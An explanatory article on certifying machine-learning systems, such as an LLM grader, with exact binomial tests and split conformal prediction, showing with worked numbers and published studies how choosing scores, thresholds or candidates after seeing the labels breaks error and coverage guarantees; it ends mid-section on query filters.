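# Fixing scores, thresholds and tuning candidates before outcome labels are seen, and why later tuning breaks statistical guarantees

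## Scores, thresholds, outcome labels and what a statistical guarantee promises

Certifying a machine-learning system means running it on cases whose true outcomes are already recorded, counting its mistakes, and making a claim, with a stated chance of being false, about how often it will be wrong on new cases. C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published the exact calculation for error counts in 1934. Researchers now apply it to language models, where it is easy to break the requirement that the recorded outcomes had no influence on the system under test. Anyone who uses the same outcomes to adjust the system and then to certify it will tend to report a lower error rate than the system has on new cases.

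In the example used below, a company wants a program, the grader, to mark AI-written answers to factual questions as correct or wrong. It will use the grader only if the grader's error rate is at most 10%. To check this, the company has 100 answers that people have already marked.

Real systems come close to this. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had language models judge other models' answers to open-domain questions without a reference answer, and used cases with known answers to limit how often the accepted verdicts were wrong.

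### From an answer to a verdict

The raw case is a question and the AI's answer. A feature map turns that text into numbers, such as the probabilities a language model assigns to the words "True" and "False" when prompted to judge the answer. A score function reduces those numbers to a single one, such as the probability of "True". (A scoring rule, such as the Brier score, is instead a formula for grading predictions against outcomes.) The threshold is the score at which the decision changes. With a threshold of 0.5, the grader marks an answer correct if it scores 0.5 or above and wrong if it scores below. The outcome label is the human marker's verdict, and the grader makes an error when its verdict differs from that label.

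Every step involves a choice that matters. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) compared several ways of getting a confidence score from GPT-4-turbo when it picks the better of two responses. On one standard benchmark, the average gap between the model's confidence and its agreement with people was 0.217 when they used the probability of the chosen verdict and 0.215 when they asked the model to state its confidence. The gap fell to 0.095 when they prompted the model several times, each time with a different human annotator's past judgements as examples, and averaged the results.

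So a score of 0.9 does not mean that the verdict is right nine times in ten. In a second experiment, on summaries, Jung and colleagues treated GPT-4's confidence as the probability that its verdict was right, and kept only the verdicts with a score of at least 0.9. The kept verdicts reached 90% agreement with people in only 42% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Labelled cases are used to link a score to a known error rate.

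The labels also need a rule. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats human evaluation as the truth and assumes that a protocol set beforehand settles any disagreement between people. Badshah and colleagues derived labels by comparing each answer with a reference answer. In one version, an answer counted as right if a measure of word overlap was at least 0.5, so the label itself depended on a threshold. A guarantee built on such labels covers only agreement with the labels, so its usefulness depends on how good they are.

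### Two limits: α and δ

The company has to pick two numbers, and readers often confuse them.

- α, the risk limit, is the highest error rate the company will accept from the grader. Here it is 10%.
- δ, the failure probability, is the highest chance the company will accept that the check passes a grader whose error rate is really above α. Here it is 5%.

α describes the grader and δ describes the check. Lowering α from 10% to 5% demands a better grader. Lowering δ from 5% to 1% demands stronger evidence about the same grader.

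Names for α and δ vary across the literature. Badshah and colleagues call δ the "significance level", while Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, notes that α is sometimes called "significance". Textbooks on hypothesis testing commonly write α for the quantity called δ here. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, use both in one guarantee, P(R ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ, where R is the selected system's true error rate over the whole population of cases, not just the labelled ones. They add that this does not guarantee that the system is the best available or that it performs equally well under all conditions.

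### The exact binomial test

The simplest check is to count errors. Suppose the grader's true error rate is exactly 10% and the company draws its 100 answers independently from the population the grader will be used on. The grader then has a 10% chance of error on each answer, independently of the others, so the number of errors follows a binomial distribution. The chance of s or fewer errors is the sum, over j from 0 to s, of C(100, j) × 0.1^j × 0.9^(100−j), where C(100, j) is the number of ways to pick j answers out of 100.

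| Errors in 100 answers | Chance of that many or fewer if the true error rate is 10% |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 2.4% |
| 5 | 5.8% |
| 10 | 58.3% |

With δ at 5%, the grader passes if it makes at most 4 errors in 100. The rule can't allow 5, because a grader with a true error rate of 10%, right at the limit, would make 5 or fewer errors 5.8% of the time. A rule that allowed 10 errors would pass that grader more than half the time.

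The calculation uses a true error rate of exactly 10% because that is the hardest case to guard against. Farzaneh and Simeone point out that the chance of a low count falls as the true rate rises, so the 5% ceiling holds for every grader that is too bad to use. For example, a grader with a 12% error rate would make 4 or fewer errors about 0.5% of the time.

The same result can be stated as an upper confidence bound, as Badshah and colleagues and Jung and colleagues do. After 4 errors in 100, the 95% upper bound on the true error rate is 8.9%, which is under the limit α. After 5 errors it is 10.2%, which is over it. Comparing the bound with α therefore gives the same decision as checking that there are at most 4 errors.

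This caution means the test can fail graders that are within the limit. A grader with a true error rate of 5%, half the limit, has only a 44% chance of passing. At 3% the chance is 82%, and at 2% it is 95%. With fewer than 29 labelled answers, no grader can pass, because a grader with a true error rate of 10% would be too likely to make no errors.

When a grader declines to judge some answers, it is allowed fewer errors, because only the verdicts it issues count towards its error rate. If it withholds its verdict on 40 of the 100 answers, it is allowed only one error in the remaining 60, because two or fewer errors would happen 5.3% of the time if its true error rate were at the limit.

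### Split conformal prediction

The second method computes a threshold from the labelled cases, here called the calibration set, rather than testing whether a given threshold is good enough. Its output for a new case is a set of possible labels. The guarantee concerns coverage, the probability that this set contains the true label. The method dates from a 2002 paper by Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes its usual form.

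For the grader, each pair of an answer and a proposed label gets a score. The score is 1 minus the probability that the grader gives to that label, so a high score means the label is a poor fit for the answer.

1. Compute the score of each of the n = 100 answers with its true label.
2. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, so the threshold is the 91st smallest score.
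3. For a new answer, keep every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the 91st smallest score is 0.7, the grader keeps every label it gives a probability of at least 0.3. An answer with a probability of 0.85 for "correct" gets the set {correct}. An answer with 0.6 for "correct" and 0.4 for "wrong" gets both labels, and the company would have to send it to a person.

The proof assumes only that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them, including the new one, does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one population satisfy this assumption. So do draws without replacement from a finite pool, even though they are not independent (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). The assumption fails if the 100 marked answers are about history and the new ones are about medicine.

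Now take the 100 calibration scores together with the score of the new answer under its true label, and suppose that no two are equal. Exchangeability makes the new score equally likely to hold any of the 101 ranks. The true label is in the set exactly when the new score is at or below the k-th smallest calibration score, which happens exactly when its rank among all n+1 scores is k or lower. So

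P(the set contains the true label) = k/(n+1).

Since k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up, this coverage is at least 1−α. For the grader it is 91/101, or 90.1%. Using the 90th smallest score instead would give 90/101, or 89.1%, which misses the target. If no scores tie, the rounding also keeps coverage to at most 1 − α + 1/(n+1). Ties can push coverage above that limit but never below 1−α.

The argument holds even if the grader is bad. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of scores that are pure noise. The sets still have the promised coverage, but they have to be so large that they are useless.

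Coverage of 90% also doesn't guarantee a 10% error rate on the verdicts that the grader issues alone. A set with both labels always contains the true one, so if half the answers get both labels and overall coverage is 90%, all the misses fall in the other half, where the grader can be wrong 20% of the time. Average coverage can also hide failures on a whole group. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, overall coverage is 90% because the sets always cover group A, which makes up 90% of people, even though they never cover group B.

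### What the probabilities range over

In the binomial test, the grader's true error rate is fixed but unknown, and only the draw of the 100 answers is random. The 5% means that if the company repeated the draw many times with a grader too bad to use, the grader would pass in at most one draw in twenty.

A grader that passes is not necessarily 95% likely to be good. If people submitted 1,000 graders with error rates just above 10%, about 24 would pass, and all 24 would be over the limit. The share of bad graders among those that pass depends on which graders people submit, which the test does not measure.

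The conformal probability is taken over random draws of both the calibration set and the new case. The company, though, will draw one calibration set and use the resulting threshold. As Boman points out, the guarantee applies to a predictor before its calibration, or to the average over all calibrations. Once the calibration set is drawn, the coverage is a fixed number that may be above or below the target.

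When scores have no ties and the cases are independent draws, coverage over repeated calibration sets exactly follows a beta distribution with parameters n+1−l and l, where l is (n+1)α rounded down. For the grader, these parameters are 91 and 10, so coverage averages 90.1% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. There is a 45% chance that the company's own threshold gives less than 90% coverage. With 1,000 calibration cases, Angelopoulos and Bates find that coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%.

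A company that wants δ-style protection can get it from the same 100 scores by using a higher score as the threshold. With the 96th smallest, the chance that true coverage is below 90% drops to 2.4%. This matches the 2.4% in the binomial test because the 4 calibration scores above the threshold correspond to the 4 errors that test permits.

Jung and colleagues chose this stronger guarantee for their judges so that it would hold for the calibration set they had, not just on average. With α and δ both at 10%, their procedure met the 90% agreement target in 90.8% of the 1,000 random splits, close to the required 90% (1 − δ).

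### What has to stay fixed

Both proofs assume that the score function is fixed before the labels are seen. In the binomial test, the 100 answers behave like tosses of one coin only if the grader stays the same throughout and was chosen without using their labels. Its threshold must also be fixed beforehand. The proof by Badshah and colleagues covers a fixed pair of thresholds. Because they then search over many pairs on the calibration set, they also report a more conservative version that corrects for the search. As Farzaneh and Simeone explain, δ and the number of labelled cases must be fixed in advance too. A grader with 5 errors fails at δ = 5% but would pass at 6%, so a company that picks δ after seeing the count has no real limit on the risk of wrongly passing a grader.

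Split conformal prediction computes the threshold from the labels, but by a rule fixed in advance, and the rank argument already accounts for this. The score function must still be fixed before the labels are seen.

The score function only has to be fixed relative to the labels used for the check, so the company may train its grader on any number of other labelled answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the training data are independent of the calibration set and the new case, the proof can hold them constant and treat the score function as fixed. A fixed function applied to exchangeable cases gives exchangeable scores. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction* that tuning on the calibration labels breaks this exchangeability, because the 100 marked answers have then helped to shape the score and the new answer has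 not.

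## Why a choice made after seeing the labels breaks the guarantee

Suppose the company has 20 candidate versions of its grader, which differ in prompt, score function and threshold. Each has a true error rate of 10% or slightly higher, so none should pass. The company runs all 20 on the same 100 marked answers, keeps the one with the fewest errors, and applies the binomial test to it as if it were the only candidate.

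### The best of 20

A candidate that the company names in advance passes if it makes at most 4 errors, which happens 2.4% of the time. If the candidates make their errors independently of one another, the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is

1 − (1 − 0.0237)^20 ≈ 38%.

If any candidate passes, the one with the fewest errors does. So the company has a 38% chance of certifying a grader it should have rejected, instead of the 5% it agreed to.

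| Candidates tried | Chance that the best one passes | Average error rate the best one shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 11% | 6.6% |
| 20 | 38% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 91% | 3.3% |

The winner's observed error rate is also too low, by about 5 percentage points with 20 candidates. This effect is usually called the winner's curse, and *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) studies it in public rankings of language models. Each model's score is unbiased by itself, but selecting the highest score introduces bias.

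The bias follows from a short argument. On any draw of 100 answers, the lowest of the 20 observed error rates is no higher than the observed rate of, say, candidate 7. Over many draws, candidate 7's observed rate averages out to its true rate. The lowest observed rate must therefore average no more than candidate 7's true rate, and the same goes for every other candidate, including the one that is really best. Writing R for true rates and R̂ for observed ones,

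E[min R̂] ≤ min R ≤ the winner's true rate.

This bias can arise even when every label is correct and the test has not leaked. Xu and colleagues point out that it comes from sampling noise, so keeping a benchmark private does not remove it.

The binomial test is invalid here because it applies to the error count of one fixed grader. The company used the smallest of 20 counts, which follows a different distribution.

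Real candidates are rarely independent, since two prompts for the same model tend to fail on the same hard questions. If all 20 made exactly the same errors, choosing between them would have no effect, and the chance of a wrong pass would return to 2.4%. Under a normal approximation, a correlation of ρ between the errors of every pair of candidates multiplies the bias by √(1−ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 roughly halves it. No pattern of dependence can raise the chance of a wrong pass above 47%, the sum of the 20 separate chances.

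More labels also shrink the bias. Xu and colleagues prove that, among models with equal true scores, it falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of test cases. With 1,000 marked answers instead of 100, the winner among the company's 20 equal candidates would show an error rate of about 8.3% on average, much closer to the true 10%. If one model is clearly ahead of the rest, its score has almost no bias, because it would win on nearly any sample.

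The certificate becomes less reliable, though. With 1,000 answers, the binomial test allows up to 84 errors, and a single grader with a 10% error rate passes 4.9% of the time. The best of 20 such graders, if they are independent, passes about 63% of the time. The winner's measured error rate is now closer to its true rate, but the pass mark has also moved closer to that rate. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, found a similar pattern in simulated privacy audits, which estimate how much a trained model reveals about single records in its training data. When the auditor picked the most favourable threshold afterwards, false results became more common as the sample grew.

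### Where the conformal proof stops

The company could make the same mistake with split conformal prediction by trying several score functions on the calibration set and keeping the one that gives the smallest prediction sets. The coverage proof then fails at the step from exchangeable cases to exchangeable scores. Wu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Conformal Optimisation*, justify that step by requiring a score function that does not depend on the calibration set. If the company uses the calibration labels to choose the function, the cases are still exchangeable but their scores may not be, so the rank argument no longer applies. Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, attribute the failure to a lack of symmetry, because the choice uses the calibration cases but not the new one.

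As an extreme example, suppose the company builds a score function that looks up the 100 marked answers in a list. It gives a score of 0 to any answer on the list paired with its true label, and 1 to everything else. All 100 calibration scores are 0, so the threshold is 0. A new answer isn't on the list, so both of its possible labels score 1 and its prediction set is empty. The new score always ranks last, and coverage is 0% instead of 90%.

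Choosing from a short list does less damage. Suppose the company has 20 score functions whose scores for true labels are independent of one another and follow the same continuous distribution, and it keeps the function whose 91st smallest calibration score is lowest. Coverage then averages about 84% instead of 90.1%. The threshold is low because the calibration answers happened to score low under that function, but a new answer is no more likely than before to score low.

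Liang and colleagues also report a bound, due to Yang and Kuchibhotla, on how far coverage can fall under independent draws when someone picks the score function that gives the smallest prediction sets from a finite list. With 20 functions and a 90% target, the bound guarantees only 74% coverage with 100 calibration cases and 88% with 10,000.

### How labels get into a choice

So far the company has compared finished candidates side by side. Labels can also shape a system in less obvious ways:

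- Features. The company reads through the grader's mistakes, notices a lot of dates, and adds a feature that flags dates.
- Score function. It computes confidence in three ways and keeps the one that agrees best with the 100 labels.
- Threshold. It tries every threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 and keeps the one with the fewest errors. Dorseuil and colleagues found several published privacy audits that had chosen thresholds like this without any correction.
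- Scoring rule. It ranks the candidates by Brier score, doesn't like the winner, and ranks them again by plain accuracy.
- Exclusions. The grader makes 6 errors in 100 and fails. The company looks at the errors again, decides that two of the questions were ambiguous, and drops them. The grader now has 4 errors in 98, which is a pass.
- Subgroup. The grader fails overall but does well on science questions, so the company certifies it for science. A related problem arises with new cases: if the company reports only on those that some data-dependent rule picks out, the calibration cases are no longer exchangeable with them, as *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) explains.
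- Stopping time. The company has people mark answers one at a time, runs the test after each, and stops at the first pass. A grader with a 10% error rate then has about an 11% chance of passing by the 100th answer, against 2.4% with a single test at the end. *Hidden Tails* (2026), on certifying claims about rare bad outcomes, lists data-dependent stopping among the practices that need error control over the whole history of an audit.
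- The risk limit α. The company computes prediction sets at several values of α and keeps the value that makes the sets conveniently small. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) warns that the coverage guarantee no longer holds if the coverage level depends on the data.

The last item needs a qualification, because the binomial upper bound does not depend on α. A company that sees 5 errors in 100 can still report, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most 10.2%. It can't claim to have met its original 10% limit, and raising the limit to 11% would only change the error rate it asks users to accept.

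### One analysis is enough

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that the problem can arise even when nobody has searched for a good result. Many people who tune after seeing the labels would deny having searched, and they may be right, but the problem would still apply to them. The paper is about p-values in psychology experiments. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect, so it follows the same logic as the 2.4% in the binomial test.

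They compare four procedures. Two are sound: running the only possible test, and choosing one of several possible tests before seeing the data. Another is "fishing", in which a researcher runs many tests and reports the best. In the last, which they think is common, the researcher runs a single test but would have run a different one had the data come out differently.

The grader example shows why that is enough to break a guarantee. Suppose 50 of the 100 answers are about science and 50 about history, and the true error rate is 10% in each. The company looks at where the errors are before choosing a test. If exactly one subject has at most one error, it tests the grader on that subject alone. Otherwise it tests all 100 answers together. Each of the three possible tests would wrongly pass the grader less than 5% of the time if the company had chosen it in advance (3.4% for either subject,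 2.4% for both together). The company runs only one test, but the grader still wrongly passes 7.3% of the time, because different samples lead to different tests and each test adds its own chance of a lucky pass.

Gelman and Loken's cases come from published work, including a 2013 study in which Beall and Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were more likely to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy compared days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days. A similar study of voting, published by Durante and colleagues in the same journal that year, compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and left out the rest. Each set of dates is defensible, and so is counting red and pink together. But a pattern in pink alone would also have fitted the theory, as would a pattern in only one of the two samples of women. Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis drawn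 from earlier work. Gelman and Loken accept this but answer that one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones, and that the data influenced which of them was tested.

A p-value gives the share of imagined repetitions of a study that would produce a result like the one observed, so it depends on what the researcher would have done with data nobody saw. Gelman and Loken admit that it seems odd to fault researchers for those hypothetical choices. They are sympathetic to a researcher who agrees that other data would have led to another paper and says "we found what we found". That researcher can still report the finding, but without the p-value.

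Exclusions and coding rules count as much as the choice of test, as Gelman says again in the title of a later blog post, *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis* (2018). Rubin (2017) gives the example of a researcher who drops a question from a questionnaire if it lowers the questionnaire's internal consistency in the current sample. The rule is sensible and the researcher runs only one analysis, but there is still a fork because some samples would lead to dropping the question and others to keeping it.

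### An unsupported guarantee can still be true

If a system is tuned after the labels are seen, the proof of its guarantee no longer applies. The tuning does not by itself show that the stated figure is wrong or that the system is bad, though critics sometimes conflate these claims.

Suppose the company tests its grader after 50 answers and, if it fails, again after 100. The proof for a single test does not cover this, but the chance of wrongly passing a grader with a 10% error rate is 4.8%, still under the 5% limit, because each of the two tests is stricter than it needs to be. In simulations by Dorseuil and colleagues, audits with 100 samples per group gave false bounds at most 3.3% of the time, also against a 5% limit, even though the auditor picked the threshold after seeing the labels. With 10,000 samples, the same practice exceeded the limit at every privacy level they tried. In conformal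 prediction, Zeng and colleagues found that tuning a few simple parameters on the calibration set usually reduced coverage very little.

Someone holding one certificate can't tell which kind of case it is. We can do the two-test calculation only because the company's rule is explicit. Dorseuil and colleagues could measure their error rate because they simulated 10,000 audits with a known true answer. They note that repeating a real audit often enough to check its error rate is usually too expensive.

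*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates a retrospective question (which candidate did best on these cases?) from an operational one (how well will the tuning procedure do on fresh cases, on average?). "Four errors in 100" is a correct answer to the first question, but it is misleading when the company offers it as an answer to the second.

The system itself may be excellent. Suppose 19 of the 20 candidates have a true error rate of 10% and the other has 2%. If their errors are independent, the 2% candidate makes fewer errors than every other candidate 89% of the time. The company would then usually pick a grader well within its limit, and a certificate for it would be true, but the ordinary binomial test would not have established that the grader met the limit.

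Gelman and Loken likewise say that the claims in the psychology papers may be correct, but that the evidence for them is weaker than reported. Dorseuil and colleagues say that the uncorrected privacy bounds are still useful as estimates but should not be used as certified limits.

### Choices that do no harm

A company can make as many choices as it likes, at any time, if the labels used for the check had no influence on them. The simplest way to ensure this is to make the choices using other labels. If the company picks the best of its 20 candidates on a separate set of marked answers and then tests only that one on the 100, the chance of a wrong pass is back to 2.4%. Wu and colleagues show that the conformal guarantee also holds, however many candidates the company compared.

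Choices made without labels can be safe too. For image classification, *ShiftGuard* (2026) sets its candidate thresholds at evenly spaced quantiles of the scores on a separate set of images, without using the calibration images.

The scores of the calibration cases can also set a threshold, as long as their labels are not used. The company might have the grader judge only the 60 highest-scoring of the 100 answers. The threshold is then the score of the 61st answer, which depends only on the scores. Given that threshold, the 60 answers above it behave like independent draws from all answers that score above it, so the number of errors among them is still binomial. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), which studies language models' answers to medical questions, proves that its test is valid by treating the threshold as given. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) similarly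 builds its 15 candidate thresholds from calibration scores. Both papers do use the labels to help choose among the candidate thresholds, and that step needs a correction.

A choice made without labels can still break the guarantee if it singles out the cases used for the check. For example, a company could write a grader that recognises the 100 texts and sends only those to a much stronger model. This requires no labels, but the error count could not be used to estimate errors on new answers. For conformal prediction, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a version of this for choosing which cases to report on. The scores of the chosen cases stay exchangeable if the selection rule treats all cases, including the new one, in the same way. One such rule keeps every case whose predicted value is above a fixed cut-off.

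One way to check whether a program reads labels it should not is to shuffle them and see whether its choice changes. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) did this for a rule that chooses how many candidate settings to consider when suppressing false alarms in intensive care. Over 15 runs, shuffling the certification labels changed none of the rule's choices. Shuffling the labels it was supposed to use changed 7 of the 15, so the rule did respond to those labels. But the researchers had introduced the rule after seeing that an earlier, fixed set of 885 settings certified poorly, and shuffling labels cannot test whether that result influenced how they wrote it.

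## How large the resulting error is in practice

Measurements of this error range from a few hundredths of a percentage point to guarantees that fail in nearly every trial. Some studies measure how far a system's true accuracy or coverage falls below the reported figure. Others measure how often a guarantee fails when its stated failure probability is, say, 5%. A guarantee can fail often even when the shortfall is small, so the studies disagree partly because they measure different things.

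### Diagnostic cut-offs and old benchmarks

Medical tests that give a continuous measurement, such as many blood tests, need a cut-off above which a patient counts as ill. Many researchers choose the cut-off that works best on their own patients and then report the test's accuracy on the same patients. Leeflang and colleagues simulated this practice in a 2008 paper in *Clinical Chemistry*. When the true sensitivity (the share of ill people the test flags) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) were both 84%, tuning just the cut-off raised the reported figures to about 90% in studies of 40 patients and about 86% in studies of 200.

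Results from machine-learning benchmarks were more reassuring. By 2019, researchers had spent years comparing models on the same test images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Recht and colleagues built a new test set that year by following the original recipe. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, and recent models lost no more than older ones. Overfitting to the old images should have made recent models lose more, so Recht and colleagues attributed the drop mainly to the new images being slightly harder. Roelofs and colleagues, also in 2019, compared public and final scores in more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a site where contestants submit predictions repeatedly, and found little sign of overfitting.

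The size of the ImageNet test set explains part of this. With 50,000 images, the standard error of an accuracy of 75% is about 0.2 points. Even the best of 1,000 equally good models with independent errors would score only about 0.6 points above its true accuracy, and the gap would be smaller for real models because they share many of their errors. A bias that small hardly affects a ranking of models that are several points apart. It could still lift a model above a fixed pass mark, but neither study examined that case.

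### Coverage lost to tuning

Zeng and colleagues measured tuning bias for conformal prediction on image classifiers. They ran each method once with separate labelled sets for tuning and calibration, and once with the same set for both, then compared how far coverage was from the 90% target. The calibration sets held 2,500 images for CIFAR-100 and 5,000 for ImageNet.

| Tuning method | Tuning bias on CIFAR-100 | Tuning bias on ImageNet |
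|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.14% | 0.04% |
| Vector scaling | 1.13% | 6.63% |
| ConfTr fine-tuning | 5.5% | 21.3% |
| ConfTr fine-tuning, class ranking held fixed | 0.04% | 0.02% |

Temperature scaling adjusts one number, which makes the classifier more or less confident on every input. Vector scaling adjusts two numbers per class, or 2,000 for ImageNet. Here, ConfTr (conformal training) retrained the network's final layer to produce small prediction sets. A bias of 21.3 points means that sets meant to contain the true label 90% of the time did so roughly 69% of the time.

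The bias grew with the amount of tuning and shrank with more labels. When Zeng and colleagues froze some of the parameters in vector scaling, the bias on ImageNet fell. When they enlarged the calibration set from 6,000 to 10,000 images, the bias fell by about half.

For a classifier with two labels, such as the company's grader, they prove that temperature scaling causes no tuning bias. Changing the temperature makes every probability more or less extreme but leaves the scores in the same order, so each prediction set contains the same labels as before.

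Zeng and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the bias when someone chooses among m candidates using n independent calibration cases:

tuning bias ≤ √(log(2m)/(2n)) + 1/(√(2n) · √(log(2m))).

With 20 candidates and 1,000 cases, the first term is 4.3 points and the second is 1.2, for a total of about 5.5 points. The error in their experiments was far smaller. With 1,000 calibration images from CIFAR-100, they saw no significant bias for RAPS, a score function whose two settings are chosen from a finite list.

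The limit is loose because the proof bounds the largest gap between observed and true frequencies over every candidate and every possible threshold, while a real procedure uses one candidate at one threshold. The formula gives 4.5 points even for m = 1, when there is nothing to choose and the tuning bias is zero. It also doesn't account for similarity between candidates, although neighbouring settings of one method produce nearly the same scores.

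The 5.5-point limit holds for every way of choosing a score function, and even a bad way can lose less coverage than that. Suppose the company has 20 independent score functions and 1,000 labels, and keeps the function with the lowest threshold, as in the earlier example with 100 labels. It loses about 1.8 points of coverage. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their limit is not tight. Using it to guarantee a bias below 1 point with 20 candidates would take about 30,000 labels.

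*Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (Pion and Vazquez, 2025) describes the limiting case of a very flexible model. A Gaussian process fits a smooth curve to data and attaches an uncertainty to each point. If the observations are free of noise, the curve passes through every one of them, and the prediction interval at each observed point shrinks to the observed value. Coverage on those points is then 100% at every promised level, which gives no information about coverage elsewhere.

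### Reusing label counts

Using labels can also do harm when nobody searches for a good setting. Many classifiers adjust their probabilities for how common each class is, and it is convenient to count the classes in the calibration set. *Calibration Count Reuse* (Chopra, 2026) shows how this can go wrong in an example with nine calibration cases, five from class A and four from class B, and a new case from class B.

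The procedure multiplies the classifier's score for each class by that class's count plus one, then rescales the results into probabilities. The counts of 5 and 4 give weights of 6 and 5.

| Case | Classifier's score, A to B | Probability of true class, weights 6 and 5 | Probability of true class, weights 6 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five calibration cases, class A | 2.5 to 1 | 0.750 | 0.714 |
| Four calibration cases, class B | 1 to 4 | 0.769 | 0.800 |
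| New case, class B | 1 to 3 | 0.714 | 0.750 |

At 90% coverage with nine calibration cases, the procedure drops a label only if all nine cases have a higher probability for their true class than the new case has for that label. With weights of 6 and 5, the procedure drops the new case's true label. Each calibration case had raised the weight of its own class, but the new case had not. Counting the new case too makes the weights 6 and 6, which raises the probability of its true label above those of the five class A cases and keeps the label in the set.

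Chopra measured the effect with three pretrained image models on three datasets, having fixed the models, sampling plan and comparison methods beforehand. With about two calibration labels per class, average coverage ranged from 87.0% to 89.1% across the nine model-dataset pairs, below the 90% target. The shortfall was statistically clear in eight of the nine pairs. With six or 20 labels per class, it was not statistically clear in any pair, and with 20, average coverage was between 89.6% and 89.9% in all of them.

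Those runs applied one round of the adjustment. In a later analysis, designed after the first results were known, Chopra repeated the adjustment until the probabilities settled. Coverage with two labels per class then fell to between 64% and 85%, and five of the nine combinations clearly fell short even with six labels per class. The 64% figure came from a classifier that was right on 95% of the images.

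Chopra constructed an artificial example in which coverage is only 0.27% even though the classifier is always right. The example has 20 equally common classes and 200 calibration labels. Every calibration case from another class outranks the new case, so the true label stays in the prediction set only if at least 20 of the 200 labels belong to its class, and the expected number is 10.

Other results in the same paper are much milder. Chopra ran the released code of Conf-OT, the published method that motivated the study, on two of its own benchmark datasets, and median coverage was between 89.5% and 90.0%. That benchmark fixes the number of calibration images per class in advance, at 16 to 18, so the counts do not vary by chance. Chopra also proves that the coverage guarantee holds for any count-based adjustment in which a class's weight never rises with its count, provided the rule was fixed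 without the calibration labels.

### Privacy audits that report the best threshold

Dorseuil and colleagues measured how often stated bounds are false in differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much a trained model can reveal about whether any one record was in its training data. A smaller limit, ε, means stronger privacy. Developers calculate ε from the design of the training method, but a programming mistake can make the real leakage larger than ε.

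An auditor checks the claim by trying to attack the model:

1. Train many models with a chosen record in the data and many without it.
2. Give each model a score, such as how well it fits that record.
3. Guess that the record was included if the score is above a threshold, and count the wrong guesses of each kind.
4. Compute upper confidence bounds on the two error rates, and convert them into a lower bound on the leakage.

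The auditor reports a violation if the lower bound is above the developer's ε. In the simulations mentioned earlier, the auditor tried many thresholds and reported the highest lower bound. The table shows how often that bound was false. At the confidence level used, it should have been false at most 5% of the time.

| True leakage (0.5 is the most private) | 100 models of each kind | 1,000 of each | 10,000 of each |
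|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 8.2% | 13.4% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 9.0% | 16.4% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 8.9% | 19.4% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 3.4% | 15.3% |

The worst figure, 19.4%, is nearly four times the allowed rate. With a threshold fixed in advance, the method gave a false bound in only 0.24% of the same audits. It has a large safety margin because it combines two cautious bounds, one for each kind of wrong guess. Choosing the best threshold raised the error rate enough to exceed that margin.

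Dorseuil and colleagues then reproduced five earlier audits that had used the best threshold, or its equivalent, and recalculated the bounds with valid methods. The table compares the best valid bound with the uncorrected one, averaged over 16 runs.

| Earlier audit | Change at ε = 1 | Change at the largest ε tested |
|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | −93% | −15% (ε = 16) |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | −74% | −12% (ε = 10) |
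| Steinke and colleagues | −34% | −13% (ε = 8) |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | −33% | −15% (ε = 8) |
| Cebere and colleagues | −32% | −5% (ε = 24) |

In the audit by Nasr and colleagues, correcting the lower bound on leakage reduced it from 0.54 to 0.04 at ε = 1. At ε = 4 and above, the uncorrected bounds were 78% to 88% of the claimed ε, which suggested that the developers' calculation was close to exact, but the valid bounds were only 46% to 75%.

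These reductions overstate the selection bias, as Dorseuil and colleagues acknowledge, because the valid methods are too conservative. A sixth audit, by Jagielski and colleagues, had already used a valid method, and switching to another valid method raised its bounds by 16% to 40%. The choice between valid methods can therefore change a bound about as much as some of the corrections did.

The "four times" figure comes from the simulation, although the paper's abstract presents it as a finding about earlier audits. The true leakage of the real models is unknown, so nobody can say how many of their bounds were false. The problem went unnoticed because most of the attacks were too weak to bring the bound near the claimed ε.

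### Thresholds in filters and retrieval

Some database systems let users filter records with a plain-language question, such as whether a summary is accurate. Asking a strong language model about every record is expensive, so a cheaper model scores all the records first. The system accepts records that score above an upper threshold, rejects those that score below a lower one, and sends the rest to the strong model. It sets both thresholds using a sample labelled by the strong model, so the outcome label is the strong model's answer.

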